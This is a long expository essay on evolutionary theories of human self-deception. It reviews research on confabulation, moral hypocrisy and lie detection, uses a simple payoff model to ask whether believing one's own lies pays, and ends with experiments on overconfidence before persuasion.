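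Ordinary usage does not settle who is right. In *A Case Study in Folk Conceptual Structure*, a set of online experiments, 160 adults read versions of four stories, including Sid's, and rated from 0 to 100 how far each was a case of self-deception. Ratings rose by about 14 points when the character ended up with the false belief, by 8 when he had known the truth, and by 6 when he meant to fool himself. Average ratings stayed above the midpoint even when all three were missing. But the test of intention was weak, because many readers thought the characters wanted to fool themselves even when the story said they did not. A further experiment, in which each person judged many cases, suggested that individuals weigh several features at once, so the disagreement is not simply between people with different definitions.

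### What the evolutionary theory needs

The evolutionary theory of self-deception doesn't need an agreed definition of the term, but its versions rest on different assumptions about the mind. Trivers originally proposed that some facts and motives are kept unconscious, which implies that the deceiver's mind still holds the truth. That implication is hard to avoid when people lie about their own actions. A man having an affair can't stay ignorant of it by avoiding the evidence. He can believe his own denial only if his memory of the affair has faded or is inaccessible while he talks.

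Self-enhancement requires only a biased search for evidence. The claims worker became overconfident without ever learning his rank, so he has no truth to suppress when he talks to his manager.

A stored truth could still be useful if it guided a person's decisions while the flattering version guided what he said. He would then avoid much of the harm of acting on a false belief, such as skipping a course he needs. This account is the most attractive to an evolutionary theorist but has the least support, since a reaction in the skin doesn't show that the truth guides decisions about training. Another problem is that if the truth can change the skin's response, it might also show in the voice or face, and self-deception was supposed to hide such signs.

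Paying people for accuracy can help tell these versions apart. A reward might lead the worker to report a truth he has stored, but if he never opened the ranking, he has nothing better to report. A reward announced early enough might get him to open it. But if he corrects himself when money is at stake, he may have recovered a truth he was unaware of, or he may have been lying all along.

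## Does the conscious self exist mainly to justify us to others?

A mind could keep the truth for making decisions and a flattering version for conversation. The psychologists Robert Kurzban and Athena Aktipis developed this possibility into a general theory of the self. Trivers had explained why people's picture of themselves contains certain errors, but Kurzban and Aktipis proposed that much of the picture exists because it improves a person's standing with others. The idea has an older source in sociology, Erving Goffman's *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life* (1959), which describes people as performers who control the impressions they give an audience.

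Other theorists have proposed that reasoning, self-esteem or conscience serves a social function. They disagree about how much of the truth a person must know for it to serve that function.

### A spokesman who knows too little

Kurzban and Aktipis (2007), in *Modularity and the Social Mind*, argue that each of the mind's specialised systems, or modules, has access to only some of the information in the brain. Modules can therefore hold conflicting information, and no central self has to reconcile it. They propose that some modules, which they call the social cognitive interface, serve to influence what others think of a person's traits, abilities and prospects. The information in these modules has to be plausible, but it need not be accurate or consistent with what other modules hold.

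Kurzban's 2010 book, *Why Everyone (Else) Is a Hypocrite*, compares the part of the mind that talks to a president's press secretary, who speaks for the government without making its decisions and can deny a scandal without lying if they have never heard of it. On this theory, the self-model includes whatever favours the person and will survive a listener's checks, and leaves out damaging facts that listeners are unlikely to discover. Its output changes what other people believe. The theory avoids the paradoxes of self-deception because the truth and the falsehood sit in different modules.

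On this theory, the claims worker should praise his own work and still sign up for the training course. If he skips it, the flattering belief is affecting his decisions as well as what he says.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor, who had done much to popularize the idea of mental modules, reviewed Kurzban's book for the London Review of Books and found its arguments thoroughly unconvincing. He disputed that natural selection implies a mind made up of modules, and that such a mind would have no self. The Times Higher Education review notes that if modules were as isolated as the theory says, a module for the self would have no contact with the others. It would then have nothing to report as a spokesman, so Kurzban needs a module that receives favorable information and misses unfavorable information.

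Ignorance of one's own mind doesn't show that such a filter exists, because people are also ignorant of neutral facts about themselves. Hardly anyone can say how they keep their balance on a bicycle, for example. Kurzban's theory predicts that people will be ignorant of discreditable facts about themselves more often than of neutral facts that are equally hard to observe.

### Conscience and self-esteem as gauges

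The biologist Richard Alexander thought that human moral systems rest on indirect reciprocity, in which people who help others receive help from third parties who saw it or heard about it. Everyone in such a group has a reason to help, but also to help a little less than others think they do. In Alexander's theory, conscience helps people deal with such conflicts of interest. *The Biology of Moral Systems* (1987) describes it as a guide to how far people can serve their own interests without running intolerable risks. Alexander observed in a 1985 article that moral philosophers, by contrast, mostly describe hypothetical societies in which these conflicts have disappeared or given way to concern for everybody.

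To protect a person's reputation, a conscience has to take in the group's rules, the person's own conduct, and the chance that others will find out and punish him. Alexander thought that people benefit from being unaware of their selfish motives, so the conscience may not take those in. It produces a warning early enough to stop the person from doing something that would ruin his reputation.

Conscience in this sense needs some of the facts that Kurzban's press secretary must not have. Suppose the claims worker is tempted to close a case without reading the file. To estimate the risk, he has to recognise that he would be cutting a corner and remember that his manager audits files. If he sees himself as careful, he won't notice the risk, and his conscience can't protect him. Both theories could be true of one mind only if the monitor and the spokesman used different information.

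The psychologist Mark Leary argues that self-esteem evolved as a gauge, which he calls the sociometer, of how much other people value their relationships with us. Early humans who belonged to groups were more likely to survive and reproduce, so a warning of rejection would have been useful. Leary (1999), in *Making Sense of Self-Esteem*, lists failure, criticism and rejection among the events that lower self-esteem, and success, praise and love among those that raise it. The gauge works through feelings about oneself, which draw attention to a threatened relationship and motivate the person to repair it. Leary and Gabriel (2022), in *The Relentless Pursuit of Acceptance and Belonging*, link the wish for acceptance to how people look, what they achieve and whether they conform.

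Leary cites evidence that self-esteem depends most on the qualities people think matter to those close to them, and that events others know about, or might learn of, affect it much more than private ones. He argues that if self-esteem were simply a private judgement, publicity would make no difference. But publicity changes more than a person's relationships. A failure that a worker's whole department saw is also harder to explain away, and may cost him his bonus.

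Researchers also disagree about what the gauge measures. Mahadevan, Gregg and Sedikides (2021) are among the proponents of hierometer theory, which holds that self-regard tracks a person's place in a status hierarchy and regulates how hard they try to rise. Their five studies, with 2,018 participants, linked higher self-esteem both to status based on education, income and occupation and to status based on respect, admiration and importance. *An Evolutionary-Psychological Interpretation of Self-Esteem*, a thesis whose two studies adapted Leary's, found that the effect of exclusion on self-esteem varied with the characteristics of the participant and of the person doing the rejecting. Leary's account of the gauge may therefore be too general.

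Whichever of these things the gauge tracks, it is for its owner's use, and nothing in Leary's theory requires it to read too high. A driver whose fuel gauge always reads slightly too high risks running out of petrol. If missing a real rejection is worse than worrying about an imaginary one, the gauge should even err towards reading too low, which fits Leary's report that the possibility of rejection alone can lower self-esteem. Leary also holds that people who protect their self-esteem are usually trying to raise their value to others. This explains why the worker would polish his shoes before an appraisal, but it explains less well why he would blame the badly designed form while driving home alone, since that doesn't make anyone value him more.

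### Reasons for other people

Mercier, whose doubts about von Hippel and Trivers came up earlier, developed a theory of reasoning with the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber. In *Précis of The Enigma of Reason* (2019), they treat reason as an ability to find and judge reasons, and give it two functions. People use arguments to convince listeners who don't trust them enough to take their word, and justifications to defend their reputations.

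The case for justification starts from the fact that people cooperate with many others who are not their relatives, so they have to judge who is competent and fair. They see only some of what a person does, and can usually interpret it in several ways, so they also rely on gossip and testimony. A reputation as a good partner affects social success and, through it, reproductive success. People therefore have an incentive to explain themselves, and others have an incentive to check the explanations. Philosophy Now's review of *The Enigma of Reason* quotes the book's summary of this view, "Reasons are primarily for social consumption", and adds that justifications help people coordinate what they expect of one another.

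On this theory, a person's account of himself includes reasons that support what he did and leaves out reasons against it. He doesn't have to hide the reasons against it, because people don't look for them. The account often leaves out the actual cause as well, since most human inferences never reach awareness. Mercier and Sperber describe people as biased and lazy when they produce reasons, but demanding and fairly unbiased when they evaluate other people's. A speaker can start with a weak reason and improve it if the listener objects.

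*The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2016) tested this difference. Participants solved reasoning problems and gave an argument for each answer. They then judged arguments that supposedly came from other people, one of which was secretly their own. Among those who did not notice, 56 per cent rejected their own argument in one experiment and 58 per cent in another. They were more likely to reject it when it supported a wrong answer. People could evidently find the flaws but had not looked for them until they thought the argument was someone else's.

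Critics doubt that reasons are mainly for other people. In *Query theory*, a commentary on an earlier paper by Mercier and Sperber, Weber and Johnson say we find out what we want by "arguing with ourselves". Mercier and Sperber call solitary reasoning a derivative use of reason and point out that it usually supports what the reasoner already thinks. Karolina Prochownik accepts that reason is social but suggests that people may also use one another's reasons to choose allies and recognise members of their group, a proposal Mercier and Sperber discuss in *Replies to Critics* (2019). A reason used this way can appeal to allies and repel everyone else.

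### Sincere explanations of things that did not happen

If people explain themselves mostly for the benefit of others, their explanations could be sincere and still wrong about why they act. Psychologists call this confabulation, and the most famous examples come from patients whose surgeons had cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres connecting the brain's two halves, to treat severe epilepsy. In most of these patients, only the left half can speak, and each half sees the opposite side of the visual field.

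In *The Integrated Mind* (1978), Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux describe testing a split-brain patient called P.S. They showed a chicken claw to the left half of his brain and a snowy scene to the right half, then had him pick matching pictures from a set in front of him. His right hand, which the left half controls, chose a chicken, and his left hand chose a shovel. Asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The left half, which spoke, had not seen the snow. Gazzaniga concluded that the left half contains an "interpreter" that makes sense of the person's behaviour after the fact. Split-brain patients are rare and most had long histories of epilepsy, so studies of healthy people are needed to show how common such explanations are.

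Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. From left to right, the pairs were chosen by 12, 17, 31 and 40 per cent of the shoppers. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied it when the researchers suggested it. Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, suggest that shoppers may have compared the pairs one after another and kept the latest unless it seemed worse. If so, their comparisons of quality would have been part of the real cause of their choices, and their answers were less wrong than they look.

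Nisbett and Wilson have other evidence that people often infer the causes of their behaviour from shared ideas about what is plausible. Observers who had only heard about a situation tended to name the same causes as the people who had been in it, and both groups could be wrong in the same way. Since the observers had no reputation to defend, this suggests that the error can arise without a wish to look good.

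Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, made it easier to check people's explanations of their choices. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. On three of the trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants caught only 13 per cent of the switches at once, and no more than 26 per cent even when the researchers counted suspicions voiced later. This failure to notice the switch is called choice blindness. Many participants explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by mentioning a feature that only the rejected face had.

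The same research group later found the effect outside the laboratory. When the researchers switched jams and teas that 180 supermarket customers had just sampled and preferred, the customers noticed no more than a third of the switches. In a survey of moral opinions with 160 participants, 69 per cent accepted at least one of two statements that the researchers had secretly reversed, and many argued for the opposite of what they had marked. Some people may have noticed and been too polite to say so, but politeness less easily explains why people argued for the reversed opinion.

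### Moral hypocrisy and the private coin

These studies gave people little to be proud or ashamed of. *In a Very Different Voice* (1997), by the social psychologist Daniel Batson and colleagues, covers a case where the honest explanation would make people look bad. Participants assigned themselves and another person to two tasks, one with a chance of a reward and one that was dull. In the first study, 16 of 20 took the better task, though afterwards only one person said this was moral. People could evidently admit to behaving badly when they had no excuse.

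In the next study, the researchers suggested that each participant flip a coin, then left them alone to do it. Ten of the 20 flipped it, and nine of those ten took the better task. A fair coin would produce nine or more wins in ten flips about once in 93 attempts. If about five really won, about four of the five losers must have ignored the result or found a way round it. In a third study, participants were more willing to accept the experimenter's assignment when it gave them the better task. Batson uses "moral hypocrisy" to mean wanting to appear moral without making the sacrifices that being moral requires. *Moral Hypocrisy* (Batson and Collins, 2011) contrasts it with moral integrity, the goal of actually being moral.

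Batson's group repeated the coin result several times, with about 85 to 90 per cent of flippers taking the better task. Those who flipped also rated their decision as more moral than did those who took the better task without flipping. Some flippers had won the toss fairly, and their sincere ratings could have raised the average. Batson tested this explanation in a 2002 paper with Elizabeth Thompson and Hui Chen and found no support for it. Another study in the paper found no support for the idea that participants cheated because they weren't thinking about the relevant social standards.

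The other participant would never see the flip, so it is unclear whom the coin was supposed to fool. In *Moral Hypocrisy*, Batson, Thompson and colleagues (1999) proposed that people were fooling themselves, either by misperceiving what they had done or by not comparing it with their moral standards. The studies supported the second explanation. People still cheated when the sides of the coin were labelled so that nobody could misread the result. The cheating stopped when people sat in front of a mirror, which makes them more aware of their standards, and those who flipped the coin then took the better task about half the time.

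Later researchers found more signs that people know what they are doing. In *Moral hypocrisy: impression management or self-deception?* (2014), three studies with 256 participants used the dictator game, in which one player alone decides how to divide money with another. Participants agreed to let a supposedly fair coin settle the payoffs only if they could fudge the result. People who were about to deceive themselves would presumably have accepted a coin they couldn't fudge. Self-deception could still be involved, since people can prefer the looser arrangement without admitting to themselves why. But participants who valued conformity more also tended to be more hypocritical, which suggests a concern with other people's opinions.

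*Are Proselfs More Deceptive and Hypocritical?* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) had participants divide money with a recipient who did not know the total, which let them report a smaller one. With 14 units to divide, a participant could claim there were 8, hand over 4 as an equal share and keep 10. This left little room for self-deception, because participants had to have the true total in mind to report a false one that made the split look equal. In a laboratory experiment with 147 valid participants, those whom a questionnaire had classed as selfish did this more when they expected the true total to stay secret. In an online experiment with 445, selfish participants faked fairness less when the recipient would learn the true total and a reviewer who also knew it would rank their offers, and more when the reviewer would see only the reported total.

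The hypocrisy experiments therefore show a bias towards looking good that the chicken shed and stocking studies do not, but much of it appears to be deliberate impression management. Kurzban's press secretary would have to be biased without knowing it. The best evidence for this is that participants who flipped the coin in Batson's experiments rated themselves as more moral, but they were answering an experimenter's questions, so they may have been managing impressions there too.

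### False explanations need not be flattering ones

Confabulation shows that people can sincerely give false explanations of their own behaviour, but not that these explanations make them look better. The split-brain patient P.S. gained no credit by saying he had chosen a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. A shopper who praises the weave of a stocking looks little or no better than one who admits to grabbing the nearest pair.

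Mercier and Sperber claim that justifications make people look reasonable, though not necessarily admirable. Saying "I have no idea why I picked the shovel" would sound odd, while a dull reason arouses no suspicion. On this interpretation, ordinary confabulations are what someone who puts little effort into justifying themselves would produce. But a mind that simply tries to understand events, including its own body's actions, would also prefer a coherent story to no explanation. People invent causes for the weather and for other people's behaviour, where they have nothing to justify.

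The usual experiments cannot separate these explanations, because participants are always answering a researcher. A better test would give people two equally plausible causes for something they did, one creditable and one embarrassing, and arrange for each to be the real cause half the time. If people's explanations are biased toward looking good, they would miss the embarrassing cause more often than the creditable one, rather than missing both equally often. If this bias persisted when people answered anonymously and were paid for accuracy, it would be harder to dismiss as deliberate image-making. Even then, the bias could be a later addition to an ability that evolved because it helped people learn from their mistakes.

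### What a solitary agent needs from a self-model

A man who lives alone in a forest still needs a self-model. He has to know that he becomes careless when he is tired, so that he puts away the chainsaw before dusk, and he has to remember where he stored his firewood and whether he has checked the traps. Overestimating himself could kill him.

Remembering one's own past and planning also seem to depend on each other. The psychologist Endel Tulving studied an amnesic patient known as K.C., who after a motorcycle accident could not recall a single episode from his life. When Tulving asked what he would do the next day, his mind was as blank as when he tried to remember the day before. K.C. is one patient with extensive brain damage, but his case fits the view that people use a record of themselves to imagine what they will do.

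A machine can benefit from a self-model without any audience. In *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling*, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson (2006) describe a four-legged robot that worked out the structure of its own body by moving and comparing the results with its predictions. When they removed part of a leg, the robot revised its model and found a new way to walk. The robot had no traits to advertise, so the experiment shows only that a basic self-model can be useful for controlling action.

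Comparing apes gives the social theories mixed support at best. Adult orangutans spend much of their time alone, yet Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call's *Apes Save Tools for Future Use* (2006) reports that orangutans and bonobos kept a suitable tool for up to 14 hours until they could use it. Orangutans can also recognise themselves in mirrors, while most gorillas tested have failed to, although gorillas live in groups. If social life were the main source of self-representation, gorillas should do better than orangutans. But orangutans may descend from more social apes, and recognising a face or saving a tool is much simpler than having an opinion of one's own character.

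The forest dweller's knowledge that he gets careless when tired is a description of his character that he uses to guide his own behavior. This counts against even a narrower claim that defenders of the public self could make, that social life produced only the part of the self-model that people put into words. Justification also needs true information. The claims worker can say that he closed a difficult case in March only if he remembers closing it, and a colleague who remembers his returned cases can contradict the rest of his account.

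## Are people good enough at spotting lies to make self-deception worthwhile?

Trivers's theory mainly concerns the risk that someone who doesn't know the facts will notice that the claims worker is lying. Believing his own account wouldn't stop a colleague who remembers the returned cases from contradicting him. So if listeners rarely notice lies, he has little to gain from believing what he says.

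In a typical experiment on lie detection, some people make short statements, about half of them lies, and other people judge which are lies. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, pooled 206 reports of such experiments, with 24,483 judges, and left out pairs who already knew each other. The judges were right about 54 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The judges called 47.55 per cent of the lies false, but also 38.66 per cent of the true statements.

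Fewer than one in seven of the 292 groups of judges averaged above 60 per cent accuracy, and the best reached 73. Bond and DePaulo think chance is the most likely explanation for the occasional high score. They also warn against dismissing 54 per cent accuracy as negligible, since the difference between how judges rate lies and truths is larger than about 60 per cent of the effects that social psychologists study. Listeners have some ability to detect lies, so the theory depends on whether that ability is enough to make self-deception worthwhile.

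### What 54 per cent is worth to a self-deceiver

Self-deception beats lying, in the inequality worked out earlier, when (p − q)(G + L) > E. The share of lies that judges called false gives p, the chance that listeners disbelieve a liar. The experiments did not measure q, the chance that they disbelieve a self-deceiver. The assumption kindest to the theory is that a self-deceiver looks exactly like an honest person, so that q is the share of truths that judges called false. With a gain of G = 10 and a loss of L = 5, the advantage is

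(0.4755 − 0.3866) × 15 ≈ 1.33.

The rounded rates in Bond and DePaulo's abstract, 47 and 39 per cent, give an advantage of 1.2. The advantage would be 15 if listeners caught every lie and believed every truth, so with strangers in a laboratory it is about a tenth of the maximum.

At these rates the liar averages 2.87 and the self-deceiver averages 4.20 minus E, the loss from acting on his false belief. The liar already does fairly well, and the self-deceiver does worse than the liar if E is more than 1.33. Sincerity also doesn't guarantee being believed, because an honest speaker still fails to convince nearly four listeners in ten.

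This calculation counts every doubt as a detection, so it assumes that a listener who disbelieves the worker also punishes him. If a doubting listener merely ignores the claim, L is zero and the advantage falls to 0.89.

### Signs that hardly anyone gives off

People are poor at spotting lies partly because liars behave much like truth-tellers. *Cues to deception* (DePaulo, Lindsay and colleagues, 2003) combined 1,338 estimates of how the two groups differ across 158 kinds of behaviour. Liars were somewhat less forthcoming and more tense, and their stories were less compelling and had fewer of the small imperfections of ordinary speech. Many other behaviours had only a weak link to lying or no detectable one. Of the 50 behaviours examined in at least six studies, only 14 differed significantly. The largest difference, in how direct and involved the speaker seemed, was 0.55 of a standard deviation.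 Someone who made perfect use of that sign alone would be right about 61 per cent of the time.

Even these figures may be too high. *Lessons From Pinocchio*, a later paper that used simulations to examine the same kind of evidence, argues that many published cues look stronger than they are because researchers ran small studies and journals favoured striking results.

The cues that do exist are mostly in what people say. In Bond and DePaulo's data, judges who saw silent video were right 50.5 per cent of the time, and in experiments that compared the two directly they did worse than judges who only read a transcript. Judges with a transcript did about as well as judges who could hear the speaker. This is a problem for Trivers, who stressed signs such as a raised voice, because a self-deceiver who removes all strain from his voice and face may be removing signs that listeners don't use.

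Listeners also look for the wrong signs. Levine (2018), a communication researcher, notes that people everywhere believe that liars avoid eye contact. A liar who knows this can look his listener in the eye, which is much easier than changing his own beliefs. He can also rehearse. In 15 studies that varied preparation time, judges found planned lies slightly harder to tell from truths than unplanned ones.

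### A dilemma for the theory

Several psychologists used this evidence against von Hippel and Trivers. Vrij (2011), in *Self-deception, lying, and the ability to deceive*, objected that they gave no evidence for their claim that people are quite good at detecting lies, and that the existing research contradicts it. If people detect lies badly, liars have little need to deceive themselves. If people detect lies well because they check the facts, believing the lie doesn't help, because a false claim fails the check even when the speaker is sincere. The theory works best when listeners read a speaker's manner well but seldom check his story.

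Von Hippel and Trivers replied that the experiments understate people's ability to spot lies. Laboratory lies carry low stakes, and the judges are strangers who usually can't ask questions. Bond and DePaulo's data allow at least a rough test of each point.

In 20 studies that varied how much speakers wanted to be believed, judges told lies from truths slightly better when speakers were motivated, by about a sixth of a standard deviation. DePaulo and colleagues also found clearer signs of lying in motivated speakers, especially when their identity rather than money was at stake. This helps the theory, since people who overrate themselves are defending their identity. But comparisons between studies showed almost no gain in accuracy, with judges right 53.9 per cent of the time about motivated speakers and 53.4 per cent about others. Motivated speakers also looked less honest whether or not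 they were lying. Judges believed 53 per cent of what they said, against 57 per cent for unmotivated speakers. The claims worker badly wants his promotion, so he may look dishonest to his manager even though he believes what he says.

Familiarity with the speaker helps a little more. In 21 comparisons, judges who had some earlier exposure to a speaker were right 55.9 per cent of the time, against 52.3 per cent for judges who had none. Friends of many years have had far more exposure than a few minutes of video can give, but Bond and DePaulo report that judgements by long-term acquaintances also come within a few points of 50 per cent. They suggest that people don't like to think of someone they know as a liar.

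Eleven studies compared people who talked with the speaker face to face with people who only watched the conversation. The two groups did not differ reliably in how well they told lies from truths, but those in the conversation were more inclined to believe what they heard. The conversations were not cross-examinations, and most of the judges could not ask for specific facts and then check them, as a manager can by asking which cases a worker closed in March and looking them up.

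A few people may be exceptionally good at spotting lies. According to Science News' *Lie defectives*, the psychologists O'Sullivan and Ekman found that some psychotherapists readily spot lies about feelings and some police officers readily spot lies about crimes. Bond and DePaulo dispute this. In 19 studies, experts did no better than non-experts when both judged the same statements.

Self-deception cannot explain why the liars in these experiments were hard to detect. They lied because a researcher asked them to, so they knew they were lying, and they still fooled about half of their judges. This weakens another argument that defenders of the theory could make, which is that lies are hard to detect today because selection has already made people good at deceiving, partly through self-deception.

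### Lies that come out later

Levine's truth-default theory instead holds that people miss lies because they normally assume others are honest, and start to doubt only when something prompts them, such as an obvious motive to lie or a fact that doesn't fit. This assumption usually serves them well because most of what people hear is true. When they do catch a lie, they usually catch it afterwards, through evidence from outside the conversation.

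Bond and DePaulo cite a 2002 study by Park, Levine and others that supports this. People asked how they had discovered a lie rarely mentioned how the liar had behaved while telling it. They had often discovered it days, weeks or months later, through physical evidence or other people.

The theory also casts doubt on how far the experiments apply to ordinary life. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses Bond and DePaulo's data from this perspective and examines the effect of making half of all statements lies. Changing that proportion changes the judges' overall score, but would not by itself change p or q, which are measured separately for lies and truths. Experimenters also make the judges decide, which is a bigger problem for the self-deception theory. Suppose that outside the laboratory a listener considers whether a speaker is lying only one time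 in four, and otherwise believes him. The self-deceiver's advantage over the liar is then a quarter of 1.33, or 0.33.

If outside evidence exposes most lies, sincerity does little to prevent detection. A manager who opens the monthly ranking will see the worker in fifteenth place whatever the worker believes. Believing his own claim could still reduce the worker's punishment, if the manager accepts that he did not know it was false. But a careful liar can also try for a lighter punishment. Bond and DePaulo suggest that the shrewdest liars keep some distance from what they say, so that they can disown it later.

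### Does believing the lie save effort?

Even when a listener notices nothing, deceiving oneself may be easier than lying. The longer version of the inequality adds the mental effort the self-deceiver saves, C, and the punishment he avoids on average, q(L − M), where M is the penalty for a sincere error. With the invented values used earlier, C = 0.5, L = 5 and M = 3, the laboratory rates give a total advantage of 1.33 + 0.3866 × (5 − 3) + 0.5 ≈ 2.61. About half of that depends on savings in effort and punishment that researchers would have to confirm separately.

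Jian, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Self-Deception Reduces Cognitive Load*, tried to measure how much effort self-deception saves. They gave Chinese students a short general-knowledge test and offered a bonus for high scores. One group had the answers at the bottom of the page, then predicted their scores on a second test without answers. These students predicted an average of 103 points, against 75 for a control group that had never seen any answers. The researchers took this as a sign that the first group had credited their success to their own knowledge rather than to the answers. A third group also saw the answers on the first test but marked their own second test, and the researcher stressed that nobody would check, so they could lie.

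Afterwards the 83 students with usable data rated how demanding the task had been. The deception group averaged 62.0, the self-deception group 33.8 and the control group 28.6. The large gap between the first two groups is hard to attribute to self-deception, because the deception group had done a different task in which they had to mark their papers and decide whether to cheat. The researchers noticed that this group also had stronger mood swings. The self-deceivers had little to hide and nobody in particular to convince. The published statistics are also inconsistent. The paper reports a test statistic of 11.29 for the difference between the groups, but its averages and spreads imply about 105.

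In Jian and colleagues' second experiment, students who had to hide words from a teacher reported less effort (33.8) than those who had to hide them from another student (57.5), but one passage in the paper reverses this result. Their conclusion is plausible, but their experiments support it only weakly. Lying may not always be tiring. Bond and DePaulo describe some everyday lies as scripted and easier than giving a scrupulously accurate answer.

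### Sweating when unsure

People who overrate themselves often have reason to doubt their self-assessment but don't know that it is wrong. Romano Cappi, Mirlisenna and colleagues (2026), in *The Body Knows What the Mind Does Not*, tested how the body reacts in that state. Thirty-two students in Italy solved sets of logic puzzles. After each set, a computer randomly told them that they were certainly among the best, probably among the best, probably among the worst or certainly among the worst. A woman posing as a lie-detection expert then asked whether they believed they were among the best, and they had to say yes and convince her.

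The researchers measured skin conductance, which rises with sweating, and the activity of two facial muscles. The skin response was about 44 per cent larger when students had to contradict a definite bad result than when they repeated a definite good one. When the feedback was only probable, the response was about 16 per cent larger than for the definite good result. Students were most confident that they had convinced the expert when the result was definitely good, less confident when it was only probable, and least confident when it was definitely bad. Neither facial muscle showed a reliable difference between the conditions.

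Romano Cappi and colleagues suggest that uncertainty lets people tell a "partial lie" more easily, which would fit the interpersonal account. If doubt also left listeners halfway between believing a liar and believing an honest person, the self-deceiver's advantage would drop from 1.33 to 0.67. But the experiment did not measure what listeners noticed. The only bodily sign that differed was sweat on the fingers, which a listener can hardly see, and the students' faces showed no difference. The students were also following instructions to say yes, and a student who was unsure of his result had not necessarily deceived himself about it. The study was small and not preregistered, meaning the researchers had not publicly committed to a plan of analysis beforehand.

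### What rate would be enough?

The theory can survive with poor lie detectors if false beliefs are cheap. When half of all statements are lies, and self-deceivers pass as honest, p − q equals twice the listeners' accuracy minus one. Self-deception therefore beats lying when accuracy exceeds

½ + E / [2(G + L)].

With G + L = 15, a false belief that lowers the believer's payoff by 1 is worthwhile only if listeners are right at least 53.3 per cent of the time, which strangers in a laboratory just manage. The threshold rises to 56.7 per cent for a reduction of 2 and to 66.7 per cent for a reduction of 5, and hardly any group of judges has reached 66.7 per cent.

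Our ancestors probably spent most of their lives among people they knew, which may have made lies easier to spot. With earlier exposure to a speaker, people detect lies with 55.9 per cent accuracy, which gives the self-deceiver an advantage of 1.77. Without it, accuracy is 52.3 per cent and the advantage is 0.68. Familiarity could therefore have more than doubled the advantage, but even then only fairly harmless false beliefs would have been worthwhile. People who knew someone that well could also have asked others about whatever they had not seen themselves.

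Being caught also does more harm when people meet repeatedly, because a companion who catches a liar may refuse to help him for years. Suppose this raises L from 5 to 50. At the laboratory rates, the self-deceiver's advantage over the liar grows to 5.33. But he now loses 13.2 on average, even if his false belief does him no harm, so he would have done better to keep quiet. Once L passes about 16, lying and self-deception both lose on average, though self-deception loses less.

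That leaves claims that matter to listeners, are hard for them to check, and won't harm the speaker too much if they prove false. A man's boast about last week's hunt is a poor candidate for self-deception, since someone else was probably there. His promise to stand by an ally in a future fight is a better one, because the ally can judge it only by his manner and past conduct.

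## Do people deceive themselves more when they have someone to persuade?

When von Hippel and Trivers published their theory in 2011, they noted that nobody had examined whether people deceive themselves more when they are trying to deceive others. Two economists, Joël van der Weele and Peter Schwardmann, independently planned to test this, and they recall in *Show me someone without an ego, and I’ll show you a loser* that a friend put them in touch. Other teams have since run similar experiments, comparing people given a reason to persuade with people given none.

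The theory holds that the prospect of persuading someone changes what people privately believe, and that the changed belief makes them more persuasive. One claim could be true without the other. For example, an employee's sincere confidence might impress a manager even if an upcoming appraisal does nothing to produce it.

### Betting on yourself

Earlier experiments mostly measured what people said in public, which may not have been what they believed. Schwardmann and van der Weele's 2017 working paper describes studies in which people claimed more confidence to impress an audience or scare off competitors, and one in which men played down their abilities when others could see how overconfident they were.

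Schwardmann and van der Weele's *Deception and self-deception* (2019) reports two experiments, with 688 people in all, in which participants were paid to say what they really thought. In the main experiment, 288 people in Munich, with an average age of 23, spent ten minutes on an intelligence test of 15 visual puzzles. The researchers put them in anonymous groups of four and paid the two best scorers in each group a small prize, but nobody learned the results until the end. After the test, the researchers told half of the participants, the contestants, that they would meet four interviewers and could earn 15 euros by convincing them that they had scored in the top half of their group. The other half heard nothing about interviews. Everyone then privately stated how likely they were to be in the top half.

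Suppose a contestant called Anna thinks she has a 60 per cent chance of being in the top half. She has to name the percentage at which she would be equally happy to bet on her own result or to enter a lottery with that chance of winning, with a prize of 3 euros either way. The computer then picks a percentage at random. If it is higher than hers, she enters a lottery with that chance of winning, and if it is lower, she wins the prize if she is in the top half. If she claims 80 per cent and the computer picks 70, she has to bet on herself, with what she thinks is a 60 per cent chance, when an honest answer would have given her a 70 per cent chance. Anna therefore does best by naming the percentage she believes. The researchers explained this, and contestants had to answer four control questions correctly before continuing.

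However, the penalty for boasting is tiny. If the computer is equally likely to pick any percentage, Anna loses an average of 6 cents by claiming 80 instead of 60, and about a quarter of a cent by claiming 64. The method works mainly because she also has nothing to gain from boasting. The researchers stressed that no other participant would see her answer. Only the researchers could compare it with what she told the interviewers.

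On average, contestants put their chance of being in the top half at 62.0 per cent, and people who had not heard about the interviews put theirs at 57.8. Since half of the participants were in the top half, a well-calibrated group would have averaged 50. The prospect of an interview therefore explains about a third of the contestants' overconfidence.

This difference of 4.2 points was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant without one person in the uninformed group, who put his or her chance at 5 per cent. The second experiment, with 400 people, was more convincing. Participants who knew about the interviews averaged 60.8 per cent and the others 54.4. Combining the two experiments gives a difference of about 6 points (95 per cent confidence interval 3 to 9), or roughly a third of a standard deviation.

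A contestant might become more confident because she hopes to win 15 euros, rather than because confidence would help her win it. In the second experiment, the researchers therefore asked people to bet on which contestants from the first had impressed their interviewers, including two who differed only in how confident they had privately been. The prospect of an interview raised confidence more among people who thought that private confidence helps to impress interviewers. The theory predicts this, but the result was only marginally significant, and people placed their bets after their own interviews, which may have influenced their answers. The effect was no larger among people who thought that interviewers reward real ability, who would have had the most reason for wishful thinking, or among people who dislike lying, who might deceive themselves to spare their conscience.

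Some participants may have raised their private answer to match what they planned to say later, so that the researchers would see them as consistent. In the second experiment, 24 per cent gave the researchers the same figure after the interviews as they had given their last interviewer. The prospect of an interview did not have a reliably larger effect on them than on the others, but the estimate was too rough to rule out a considerable difference.

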